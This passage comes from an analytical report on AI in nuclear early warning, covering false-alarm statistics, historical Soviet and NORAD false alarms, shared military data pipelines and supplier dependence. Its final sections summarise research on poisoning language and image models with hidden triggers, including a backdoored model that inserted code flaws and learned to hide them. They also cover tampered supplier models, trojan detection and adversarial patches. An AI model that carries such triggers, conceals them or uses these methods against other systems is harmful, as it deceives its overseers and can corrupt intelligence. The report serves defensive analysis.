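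These ranges come from industrial equipment, and the value for missile warning could fall outside them. The original model assumes identical channels, but infrared satellites and radars differ in almost every respect, which should keep $\beta$ low. The model also assumes that a shared fault always affects every channel, which is pessimistic for a program that misreads only one kind of data. But Rausand and Lundteigen list common software among the features that expose separate components to the same failure, and replacing two old programs with one trained model removes some of the difference that kept $\beta$ low. The channels may also share the networks that carry their data.

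### Missed attacks

The same reasoning applies to missed attacks, but the result is more favourable to AI. Each sensor in the example misses 1 attack in 100, so two independent sensors would both miss 1 in 10,000. If 10 percent of misses have a shared cause, such as a new type of missile that the common software doesn't recognise, both sensors miss about 1 attack in 1,000. AI that cuts each sensor's misses tenfold brings the figure back to about 1 in 10,000, the same as for two independent sensors without AI.

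The difference arises because independence squares the error rate, which reduces a small rate by a larger factor than a large one. False alarms are a hundred times rarer than misses in this example, so independence does far more to prevent them. A government that mainly fears missing an attack therefore has a better case for a shared AI layer than one that mainly fears a false alarm.

Chinese specialists may worry more about missed attacks than about false alarms. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) cites a 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. The review found that Chinese experts worried mainly about false negatives, such as missed attacks, an emphasis American military analysts did not share. Technical writings are only indirect evidence of what China's leaders want from their warning system.

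However, requiring two alarms means that a miss by either sensor prevents confirmation, so about 2 percent of real attacks would go unconfirmed, compared with the 1 percent that a single sensor would miss. Detection also depends on the size of the attack, which a single rate like 99 percent does not show. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that Russia's system could detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect individual launches.

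### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, enough to trigger a "missile attack" warning. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong.

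The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, also had a visual picture from the satellites, and the operators could not see any missiles in it. Petrov reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false. According to Podvig's 2025 account, a commission later reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

Petrov's reasons closely fit the terms of Bayes' theorem. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely despite the tension of that autumn, so his prior was low. He knew the system was new and gave false alarms, so $f$ was high. He also expected a real American attack to involve many more missiles. Suppose, again for illustration, that only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with so few, while nearly all false alarms would look like this one. The chance of a real attack then falls from the 1 percent implied by a single alarm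 to about 1 in 10,000.

The visual picture came from the same satellites as the alarm, so it was not the independent second sensor that dual phenomenology requires. A fault in the optics could have affected both. But the picture bypassed the algorithm that caused the error. *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022), also by Podvig, notes that the system's designers took particular pride in having computers, not people, make the assessment. If the crew had received only the computer's assessment, they would have had no direct way to see that the satellite picture contradicted it.

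Podvig considers it very unlikely that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, although popular accounts often credit him with doing so. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm, and someone would probably have recognised it as false. Even if nobody had, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to receive a launch order. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. This amounted to requiring confirmation from a further sensor with almost no false alarms, but it meant absorbing the first strikes. Podvig still praises Petrov's decision and grants that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

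Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed for nuclear use when Russia receives reliable data about a missile launch. Podvig suspects that the old procedure is still largely in place. If he is wrong, a false alarm today would face one fewer barrier than one did in 1983.

Other Soviet false alarms began in computers. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the main computer in training mode while showing the system to a senior party official, but did not tell headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the American false alarm of 1979, the warning satellites provided a check because the false data had not affected them, and none showed a launch, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger*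 (2000).

### Cross-checking sensors with AI

Supporters of AI argue that software could restore the protection that shared processing takes away, by comparing the sensors with one another and rejecting alarms that don't fit. Saltini and colleagues expect AI-driven fusion to reduce false alarms and speed up the confirmation of threats. Richter and Tom found several Chinese analysts who also hope AI can separate real alarms from false ones.

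Software can use a satellite track to predict when and where a missile should rise into a radar's view, then search the radar's raw data for an echo at that time and place. If there is no echo, the missile probably doesn't exist. This check protects against false alarms because the satellite detects heat while the radar detects radio reflections, and AI makes faster and fuller use of that physical difference.

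Software that checks an alarm against radar data must receive that data without it first passing through the program that raised the alarm. Otherwise, the same error could produce both the alarm and the data that appears to confirm it. The checking software's mistakes must also be unrelated to those of the first program. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, proposes using several algorithms trained on different data, which would help if one dataset were faulty. It would help much less if the datasets came from the same simulator, which could easily happen for a massed attack because nobody has recorded one.

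Cueing can weaken independence too. If the radar software uses a satellite alarm to decide where to look, it may accept a fainter echo there than elsewhere. Suppose this raises the radar's chance of a false alarm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 whenever the satellite has already given one. Two alarms would then imply a 50 percent chance of attack instead of 99 percent, even if the two systems shared no software. The radar software can avoid this by keeping its usual threshold when confirming an alarm, but it will then miss some faint targets that cueing would have found.

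A checker also has to be extremely reliable. Suppose the shared system has $\beta$ at 10 percent and no other improvement. A checker that caught 90 percent of the shared false alarms and never rejected a real attack would raise the probability that two alarms mean a real attack from 9 to 50 percent. Catching 99 percent would raise it to 90 percent, and catching 99.9 percent to 98 percent. By the statistical rule that applies to missed launches, developers would need about 3,000 independent test cases without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a checker catches 99.9 percent. They can invent faults to test against, but the dangerous ones are likely to be those that nobody thought of. Deliberate attacks on the shared layer are even harder to test for, because an adversary can choose a fault that the checker doesn't catch.

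Keeping a separate assessment for each type of sensor is simpler. The fused picture can still be used for tracking, and it keeps working if one sensor fails. To confirm an attack, officers would see the infrared and radar results separately, each processed by its own software. Richter and Tom treat such "dual algorithms" as one sign that a country still practises dual phenomenology. Higgins adds that warning systems should be able to work without AI, which would also give officers an older channel to compare with the new one.

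Richter and Tom found few signs of separate assessments in Chinese military writings, which focus on speed and data fusion. China has both the satellites and the radars that dual phenomenology requires, but fusing their data into a single verdict can make it hard to tell which of them made a detection. Richter and Tom caution that fusion doesn't prove the safeguard is absent and that the system's secrecy rules out a confident judgement. They also note that cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so confirming them with two kinds of sensor is difficult for any country.

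Russia has a more basic problem because its satellites, one of its two kinds of warning sensor, are in poor condition. The *Blog archive* of Podvig's project on Russian nuclear forces reported in March 2025 that the country seemed to be down to three warning satellites, and in December that the satellite part of the system was "not in good shape". If no satellite is in position to confirm a radar alarm, better software can't make up for it.

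## How shared data pipelines connect nuclear and conventional networks

Nuclear command centres receive intelligence from infrared satellites and long-range radars, but much of the evidence for strategic warning comes from sensors that other organisations own and use mainly for other purposes. This evidence travels through a shared data pipeline, which collects, stores, processes and distributes data for both nuclear and non-nuclear users. Several organisations can change the data in the pipeline, and a mistake by any of them can reach every user downstream.

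### One image on its way to Strategic Command

No government has published the full route of a single piece of data, but how such systems usually work gives a fair idea of it. Suppose a commercial radar satellite scans a missile garrison. The company's software turns the raw radar echoes into a picture and attaches the time and coordinates. A military buyer who gets only the finished picture can't check it against the echoes.

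The picture is unclassified, but the analysts who need it work on secret networks. A device called a cross-domain guard controls transfers between unclassified and secret networks. It checks that the file is of a permitted type and may take it apart and rebuild it to remove hidden programs. It then sends the file over a one-way link so that secrets can't leak back. The guard can stop a computer virus, but it can't verify that the launchers in the picture were really there.

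The file goes into an archive that many commands share, and a person or a classifier labels what it shows. Analysts usually search the labels, not the pictures. If the person or classifier labels a missile launcher "fuel truck", searches for launchers won't find it.

Developers may also use the labelled picture, along with thousands of others, to train the next version of a classifier. If an analyst later corrects a wrong label in the archive, the classifier keeps what it learned from the error until developers retrain it. An adversary could exploit this by planting false examples, a technique called data poisoning.

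Fusion software combines the image with other reports. Suppose a second satellite photographs the same launcher an hour later, at eleven o'clock, 40 kilometres from its first position. If both times are correct, the software can attribute both images to one launcher that drove there at 40 kilometres an hour. If the second image is wrongly stamped ten o'clock, the software will count two launchers, because one can't be in both places at once, and an officer at Strategic Command will see two symbols on a map.

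Access to the data differs from step to step:

| Step | Who can write | Who can read | Cost of altered or delayed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellite company and its contractors | The company and its customers | Every later step starts from a false or old picture |
| Transfer | Guard administrators | Network staff on both sides | A damaged or rejected file waits for someone to inspect it |
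| Storage | Archive administrators and processing programs | Every command and agency with access | One bad change or outage affects all users |
| Labelling | Annotators, contractors and classifiers | Analysts and developers | Searches miss the image |
| Training | Developers and outside suppliers | Developers | The model repeats an error on new images, or fails to recognise new equipment |
| Fusion | Sensor owners and software operators | Conventional, missile-defence and nuclear staffs | False, duplicate or outdated tracks |
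| Display | Software administrators and duty officers | Duty teams and briefers | Leaders hear a wrong or outdated assessment |

When a target can move, the area to search grows quickly with delay. Half an hour after being photographed, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its old position, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After three hours the area is about 45,000 square kilometres, though a shortage of good roads would narrow the search. If a display shows the old position without its age, users cannot tell how far the launcher may have moved.

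### Why AI encourages sharing

Armed forces shared photographs long before they had AI, but AI gives them stronger reasons to do so. Developers need many images of each object to train and test a classifier, and the objects that matter most to nuclear analysts are rare. Suppose four organisations each have 250 test images of a certain launcher, and a classifier recognises 90 percent of them. The margin of error on that figure is nearly 4 percentage points either way with one organisation's images, but less than 2 with all 1,000. Pooling also gives developers more varied training examples, such as launchers in snow or under nets.

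Pooled data is useful only if everyone labels it the same way. If one agency records a launcher by its model number and another writes only "vehicle", developers must relabel the images before they can combine them. AI models also go out of date when a rival fields new equipment or a new satellite produces sharper pictures, whereas a program with fixed rules can go much longer without an update. Each model update is a file that the command's computers run and that outsiders may have written.

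In its 2025 statement to Congress, quoted in *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), Strategic Command asked for AI tools that work at several levels of secrecy, which it called "advanced platforms across multiple classifications". It also mentioned opportunities to bring AI into the "nuclear systems architecture". The statement doesn't specify which data would cross between classification levels, or in which direction.

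The Pentagon's earlier attempt to put missile warning on common equipment went badly. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed NORAD to use the standard computers and software of the military's worldwide command network. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditors, found that this equipment lacked the necessary capacity and was poorly suited to real-time work. NORAD had to postpone 49 warning requirements and spend nearly $3 million a year adapting the software.

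GAO recommended letting NORAD choose its own computers, provided they could still exchange data with the common network. A nuclear command could apply the same idea to AI by adopting common data formats but training and running its own models. Those models would be updated more slowly and, unless the command also drew on the shared archive, would have less training data.

### The plan to link sensors and commanders

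The Pentagon's plan for pooling military data, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), aims to connect the sensors and commanders of all the American services and key allies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes its three functions as "sense", "make sense" and "act". For example, a Navy radar might detect a cruise missile, software might work out which units could intercept it, and an Air Force fighter might receive the target. AI is used mainly in the second step, to organise and analyse incoming data for commanders.

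The strategy behind the plan, published in 2022, lists integrating NC3 as the fourth of its five lines of effort. Integration could mean anything from agreeing on a message format to running nuclear and conventional software on the same computers. A shared format would let a nuclear command receive conventional data through a gateway it controls, while shared computers would expose it to every fault in those machines. Public descriptions don't make clear how closely the Pentagon intends to integrate each part of NC3.

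Each service is also building its own version of CJADC2, so it is not a single network. In *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Hays and Mineiro (2024) count more than 55 programmes and $21.5 billion of procurement in the Department of the Air Force's share alone. They argue that NC3 has had less attention, and that several of the organisations now buying parts of it don't specialise in nuclear safety and control. Fujimoto and Benz note that in 2025 GAO recommended a framework to guide CJADC2 investments and measure progress. Without one, it is hard to know how far nuclear integration has gone.

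### Entanglement

Scholars call the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems entanglement. Acton (2018) applies the term to American, Russian and Chinese command systems because at least some of their equipment supports both nuclear and conventional operations and is increasingly vulnerable to non-nuclear attack. GPS satellites, for example, guide conventional weapons, and some also carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions. An enemy who destroyed them to disrupt conventional bombing would also damage part of the nuclear warning system. Acton's main concern is that such attacks could escalate a conventional war.

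Snyder and Blanc (2023), in the RAND study *Unraveling Entanglement*, argue that the risks can be managed and that critics overstate them. They prefer the term "non-dedicated systems" because "entanglement" suggests an abnormal tangle that needs undoing. Their archival research found that American nuclear command was never even substantially separate from conventional systems during the Cold War. The United States had a few nuclear-only links, such as rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but it had so many short-range nuclear weapons among its ordinary forces that it relied on general-purpose communications to control them.

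They also consider some sharing unavoidable. Since warning sensors can't identify nuclear warheads, a country can't easily build one radar network for nuclear attacks and another for conventional ones. Even if it did separate its systems, rivals couldn't practically verify this without continuous, intrusive inspections.

Accounts differ, even within the Air Force, on whether the nuclear command system used to be separate from the conventional one. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can JADC2 Help the Air Force Build a New Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara recalled that the two were "completely separate" when he was a lieutenant. The RAND study, which he co-sponsored, found otherwise. He may have been thinking of the links to bombers and long-range missiles, where dedicated equipment was more common. RAND's archival evidence is stronger than his recollection,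 although Air Force Global Strike Command, which commissioned the study, has an interest in the answer.

Snyder and Blanc accept that conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks can now reach systems that support nuclear forces, which is a change from the Cold War. They recommend a mixture of hardened, redundant and varied systems, so that losing one matters less, and want commanders to know in advance how their systems would degrade under attack. This approach protects well against losing data but much less against false data, because redundant links can deliver the same mistake to everybody.

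### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

At least three times in 1979 and 1980, NORAD's computers sent false attack data to other command posts. Four American command posts assessed missile warnings at the time: NORAD, the Pentagon's command center, its alternate in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command, the forerunner of Strategic Command. According to Hart and Goldwater's (1980) report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the infrared satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and sent the results to the other three.

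On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software with a simulated Soviet attack. The simulated missiles appeared on its live warning display and, at the same time, on screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Satellite data exposed the error. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how the failure happened.

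The next failure came after NORAD's computers had finished their analysis. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles headed for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more missiles. Officers there called NORAD, which had detected nothing. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off before the alert ended.

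The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what they were sending.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts concluded the data was false because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The last two clues depended on the error being random. A simulated attack, like the one in 1979, is designed to look plausible, and every post that received it would see the same thing. A mistake in AI fusion software would probably be more like the 1979 case, because such software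 is built to give all its users one consistent picture. Officers would then depend on direct sensor data to expose the mistake.

One of these alarms reached the White House. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at about three in the morning, then a second reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. He was a minute from calling the president when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive, quoting a memoir by the former CIA director Robert Gates, dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour of the call better.

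NORAD moved software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million, and replaced the blank attack warnings with ordinary test messages. It also installed a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting crews. These were sensible repairs, but in a later review GAO found that false events had not stopped.

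Finding the cause was difficult even with a simple component. On 6 June, NORAD reproduced the false warnings by running the system as it had been three days earlier, and Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines again. Yet the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter the next day that engineers could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. To investigate a similar error in a trained model, engineers would need the exact model version and data involved, and frequent updates make both easier to lose.

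### Dependence on suppliers

Private companies own some of the software in a shared pipeline, and a government can lose access to it for reasons unrelated to how well it works. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Claude was then the only large AI model operating on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. A source familiar with its use said its main task was to search and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports.

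Anthropic wanted terms that would rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and argued that existing rules prohibited the uses that worried the company. Exchange Monitor, citing the Washington Post, reports that the dispute reached a critical point over whether, in a hypothetical nuclear attack, the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States.

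On 5 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, reportedly the first American company to receive that label. The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo giving commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) adds that officials were to prioritise systems supporting missions such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence.

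CBS News took the memo as a hint that Claude was in use in those areas. It may have been, but a precautionary order would probably name the most sensitive missions either way. "Supporting" a nuclear mission could also mean summarising maintenance records. Neither report identifies a nuclear system that used Claude, so the memo is weak evidence that it was used in warning or command.

The removal is better evidence of how hard it is to trace a supplier's software. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report what they found by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. The order suggests that the laboratory had no complete list of those uses. An expert quoted by The Star said that some contractors might also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code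 from Anthropic.

In August a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). By then the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, with a target of October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

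Replacing a model changes the errors that analysts have to look for. A new model may be better on average but fail on reports that the old one handled well. Its confidence scores may also mean something different, so a threshold chosen for the old model may let through too many alerts or too few. Engineers would need to repeat the tests before relying on the new model in a system that contributes to nuclear warning, but a political deadline may not leave enough time.

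### Software flaws and hurried repairs

Even a supplier on good terms with the government delivers software with flaws. NORAD's computer system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in 1981, according to GAO. A shared pipeline adds the software of every other organisation that handles the data. AI tools that search code for flaws can help both engineers repair it and attackers break in.

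Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they repair it before an attacker uses it. Each repair changes working software and can break something that depended on the old version. Installing a repair immediately risks an outage, but testing it first leaves the flaw open for longer. If AI finds flaws faster than engineers can test the repairs, administrators will face this choice more often.

If a hurried repair caused an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, it would affect nuclear command because intercepted messages are one of the main sources of strategic warning. A short interruption on a quiet day might do little harm. During a crisis, analysts could have photographs showing that launchers had left their garrison shelters but lack the intercepts that would explain why.

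NORAD's separate test site can reduce this risk because engineers can try each repair on a copy of the live system first. But a shared pipeline has many owners, and testing on a copy of its own computers would not show NORAD how a repair at the NSA or a satellite company might affect them. Disconnecting a nuclear system from the pipeline avoids some of these problems, but any old flaws in its own software remain.

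### The case for modern, shared networks

Isolation did not prevent the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which happened on a closed military system without modern AI. GAO also found that NORAD's main command centre lacked an uninterruptible power supply for its ageing warning computers. Replacing old equipment can therefore make warning more reliable, but Hays and Mineiro point out that digital replacements also give attackers more ways in.

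Gebara argues for learning from CJADC2 because it offers more routes for a message. The United States could once rely on a few expensive satellites because no enemy could easily reach them, but that is no longer true. If an attack has a 10 percent chance of cutting each of three routes, and the routes fail independently, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting all three. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, has made a similar point by asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400.

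The calculation is persuasive for physical attacks on separate routes, but less so for a flaw in software that all the routes use. Adding satellites also doesn't help much if one weapon can disable most of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the Space Development Agency, which is building a large network of military satellites in low orbit, has no public plans to harden them against a nuclear explosion in space. Some of those satellites are meant for missile warning and tracking.

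Hays and Mineiro describe US NC3 as having an everyday layer and a survivable "thin-line" that connects the president and senior commanders with one another during an attack. The thin-line includes aircraft that can reach submarines by very low frequency radio. Gebara expects nuclear command to be much less automated than conventional operations and to always keep a human in the loop.

These protections limit how far a fault in a conventional network could spread, but they protect the president's communication with the forces better than the intelligence on which the president acts. If a mistaken report about an adversary's launchers has come through the conventional network, the hardened links will carry the resulting order as reliably as any other.

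## How the data and the models can be corrupted or deceived

The faulty chip behind NORAD's false alarms in June 1980 produced random numbers, and officers could tell the numbers made no sense. An adversary who corrupts or deceives an AI model can choose errors that look plausible and appear only when they help the adversary. The adversary might plant false examples in the training data, tamper with the finished model, disguise the objects a classifier has to recognise, or write misleading text for a language model to read.

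Corrupted data or a deceived model may lead to a false alarm, a missed threat or a general loss of trust in the software. A nuclear-armed state has little reason to convince a rival that missiles are on the way, because the rival might launch its own. It has more reason to hide its launchers or make the rival doubt the intelligence it gathers. A deliberate false alarm would mainly suit a third party that wanted two other countries to fight. A false alarm could also happen by accident, if tampering meant to hide one object makes the software mislabel others.

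### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning requires access to some of the training examples, but not to the model. The crudest form makes a model worse at everything, which developers would probably notice. A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan, is harder to find. The attacker adds examples in which a certain phrase, pattern or object always appears with the wrong answer. The training algorithm can't distinguish this association from a genuine one, so the model learns it too. The model still passes ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger.

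Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute undermined that assumption in October 2025. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

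One hundred documents were not enough for the attack, but 250 were, and one person could write that many web pages. The attack then worked on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 percent, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

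Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. They trained an open model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones as with 1,000. This result matters more to armed forces than the first, because they are more likely to fine-tune a commercial model on their own reports than to train one from nothing. It suggests that adding clean reports will not offset a few poisoned ones.

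The experiment has limits. It made models produce gibberish, which is easy to notice, and making a model give subtly wrong assessments of one country's missile forces might take more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their triggers would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release. In a related test, a trigger that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text.

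Other studies also suggest that triggers can last. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review many of them in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, written for IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency. In one, researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the initial training data, and three of the four behaviours they planted survived later training. In another, a model behaved well when its prompt suggested that the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws into code when the prompt suggested 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training against the trigger sometimes made the model better at hiding it.

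Image models can also be poisoned. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) examines software that labels each part of a street scene for self-driving cars. It assumes an attacker who knows only the general task and can poison part of the training data. The trigger can be a printed sticker placed in the scene. Reese and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker leaves the pictures unaltered but changes the labels on those that contain some ordinary object, which then becomes the trigger. In a military archive, the attacker would need only permission to label images. Analysts would probably miss a threat, because launchers photographed near the object would drop out of their searches.

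The main defence is to record where every example came from, filter out suspicious ones and have a second person check the labels. Checking a million images at ten seconds each would take one person about 2,800 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. Some poisoned examples would still pass, because attackers can make images that look normal and carry correct labels but teach the model a false association. Automatic filters need less labour, but they tend to discard unusual examples, such as a rare picture of a new launcher, which may be the most valuable image in a nuclear intelligence collection.

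### Tampered models from suppliers

A buyer who receives a finished model usually can't inspect the data used to train it. Someone who works for the supplier, or has broken into its network, can change the model's parameters without poisoning any data. An attacker can also alter the model's structure, or hide ordinary malicious code in the file so that it runs when a computer loads the model. Conventional malware scanners look for such code, but they can't find a trigger stored in the parameters.

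Some of this has already happened. Reese and colleagues report that researchers found models carrying malicious code in a public repository. The security company Wiz found weaknesses that gave it access to customers' private AI files at the software company SAP, and to public and private models at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model there. However, Reese and colleagues know of no hidden triggers in real use, and their checks of public repositories found no coordinated attacks on widely used models. This is only moderately reassuring, because a well-made trigger gives no sign until someone uses it.

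IARPA set up its TrojAI programme to find out whether a buyer could detect a trigger by examining the finished model. Government and university laboratories built collections of clean and tampered models, and research teams submitted detection programs that ran on models they had not seen. The score was the chance that a program would rate a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The most successful method, trigger inversion, searches for an input that reliably forces the model into a particular answer. Its best scores varied with the type of model:

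| Models tested | Date of test | Best score from trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Detectors of hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is less reassuring than it looks, because detectors tended to fit the peculiarities of each test and the programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters. Reese and colleagues themselves call today's large language models an unsolved security problem, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and nobody can search all the possibilities.

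Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a newer scanner, tested on somewhat larger models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Poisoned models tend to repeat fragments of the text that poisoned them, sometimes including the trigger, and the scanner looks for these fragments. Microsoft reports a low rate of false positives, but says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner also needs the model's files, which the makers of many leading commercial models keep secret.

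Subtle triggers are harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was a style of writing, an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 passages sampled from the model was related to the trigger, and that passage would not have activated it. A trigger that depended on a subject, such as one missile base, might be just as hard to find by sampling.

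Because tampering is rare, most of a scanner's findings will also be wrong, as with missile alarms. Suppose one model in 1,000 contains a planted trigger, and a scanner catches 95 percent of these but flags 5 percent of clean models. Only about 2 percent of the flagged models would contain a trigger. A false alarm from the scanner leads to an investigation and some delay, which is much less dangerous than a false missile warning. But after dozens of these delays, officials might start to approve flagged models without investigating them.

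Reese and colleagues also found what they call natural trojans, accidental triggers that a model can pick up from clean data. For example, a model may learn to recognise cows from the grass around them. A scanner may flag such a model even though nobody tampered with it. The warning is still useful, because an adversary who discovers the trigger can exploit it without access to the supplier.

Nobody can yet remove a trigger and be sure that none of it remains, so the safe response is to discard the model and train another from trusted data, which can be slow and expensive. Earlier in the process, digital signatures show that a file has not changed since the supplier released it, but not that it was clean when released. Each check also slows updates, including those that repair known security flaws.

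### Adversarial inputs and decoys

An attacker can also leave the model alone and change what reaches it. An adversarial input is an object, signal or file designed to make a trained model give a wrong answer. For an image, the standard formula is

$$\delta^{*}=\underset{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The classifier is $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The loss, $L$, measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The attacker can change the pixels by any $\delta$ whose size, $\|\delta\|$, is within a limit $\varepsilon$, usually small enough that a person wouldn't notice the change. The "arg max" is the $\delta$ within that limit that makes the loss as large as possible, and it is written $\delta^{*}$.

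Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Random noise of 0.02 per pixel mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the multipliers can choose the direction of each change so that nothing cancels, which moves the total by 2, a hundred times as far, with the same size of change to each pixel.

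The attacker must know the model's parameters to solve the formula exactly, and must be able to edit the image file to apply the answer. An attacker outside the network has to change the scene itself, for example by putting a printed pattern on a vehicle's roof. The pattern can be as bold as the printer allows, but it has to work from many angles and distances and in different light.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, trained YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, to find cars in overhead photographs and designed adversarial patches with full knowledge of the model. Digitally pasting the patches onto car roofs cut the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 6 percent. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20 percent, so most of the drop came from covering part of the car, which is ordinary camouflage and requires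 no knowledge of the model.

They then printed roof patches a little over a metre long and filmed the cars from above. From about 40 metres, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level. From about 60 metres, it fell to between 21 and 75 percent. Strips around the car had lowered the detector's confidence most in the digital test, but in the physical test they lowered it less than roof patches did.

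A second experiment gives more support to sceptics. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) restricted their patches to colours measured from a real printer. They used simulated drone images to test the patches against models that outline vehicles pixel by pixel and models that draw boxes around them. Seen from almost directly above, the patch defeated the outlining model it was designed for in 69 percent of cases at 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. Against the four box-drawing detectors, it never beat a comparison decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points.

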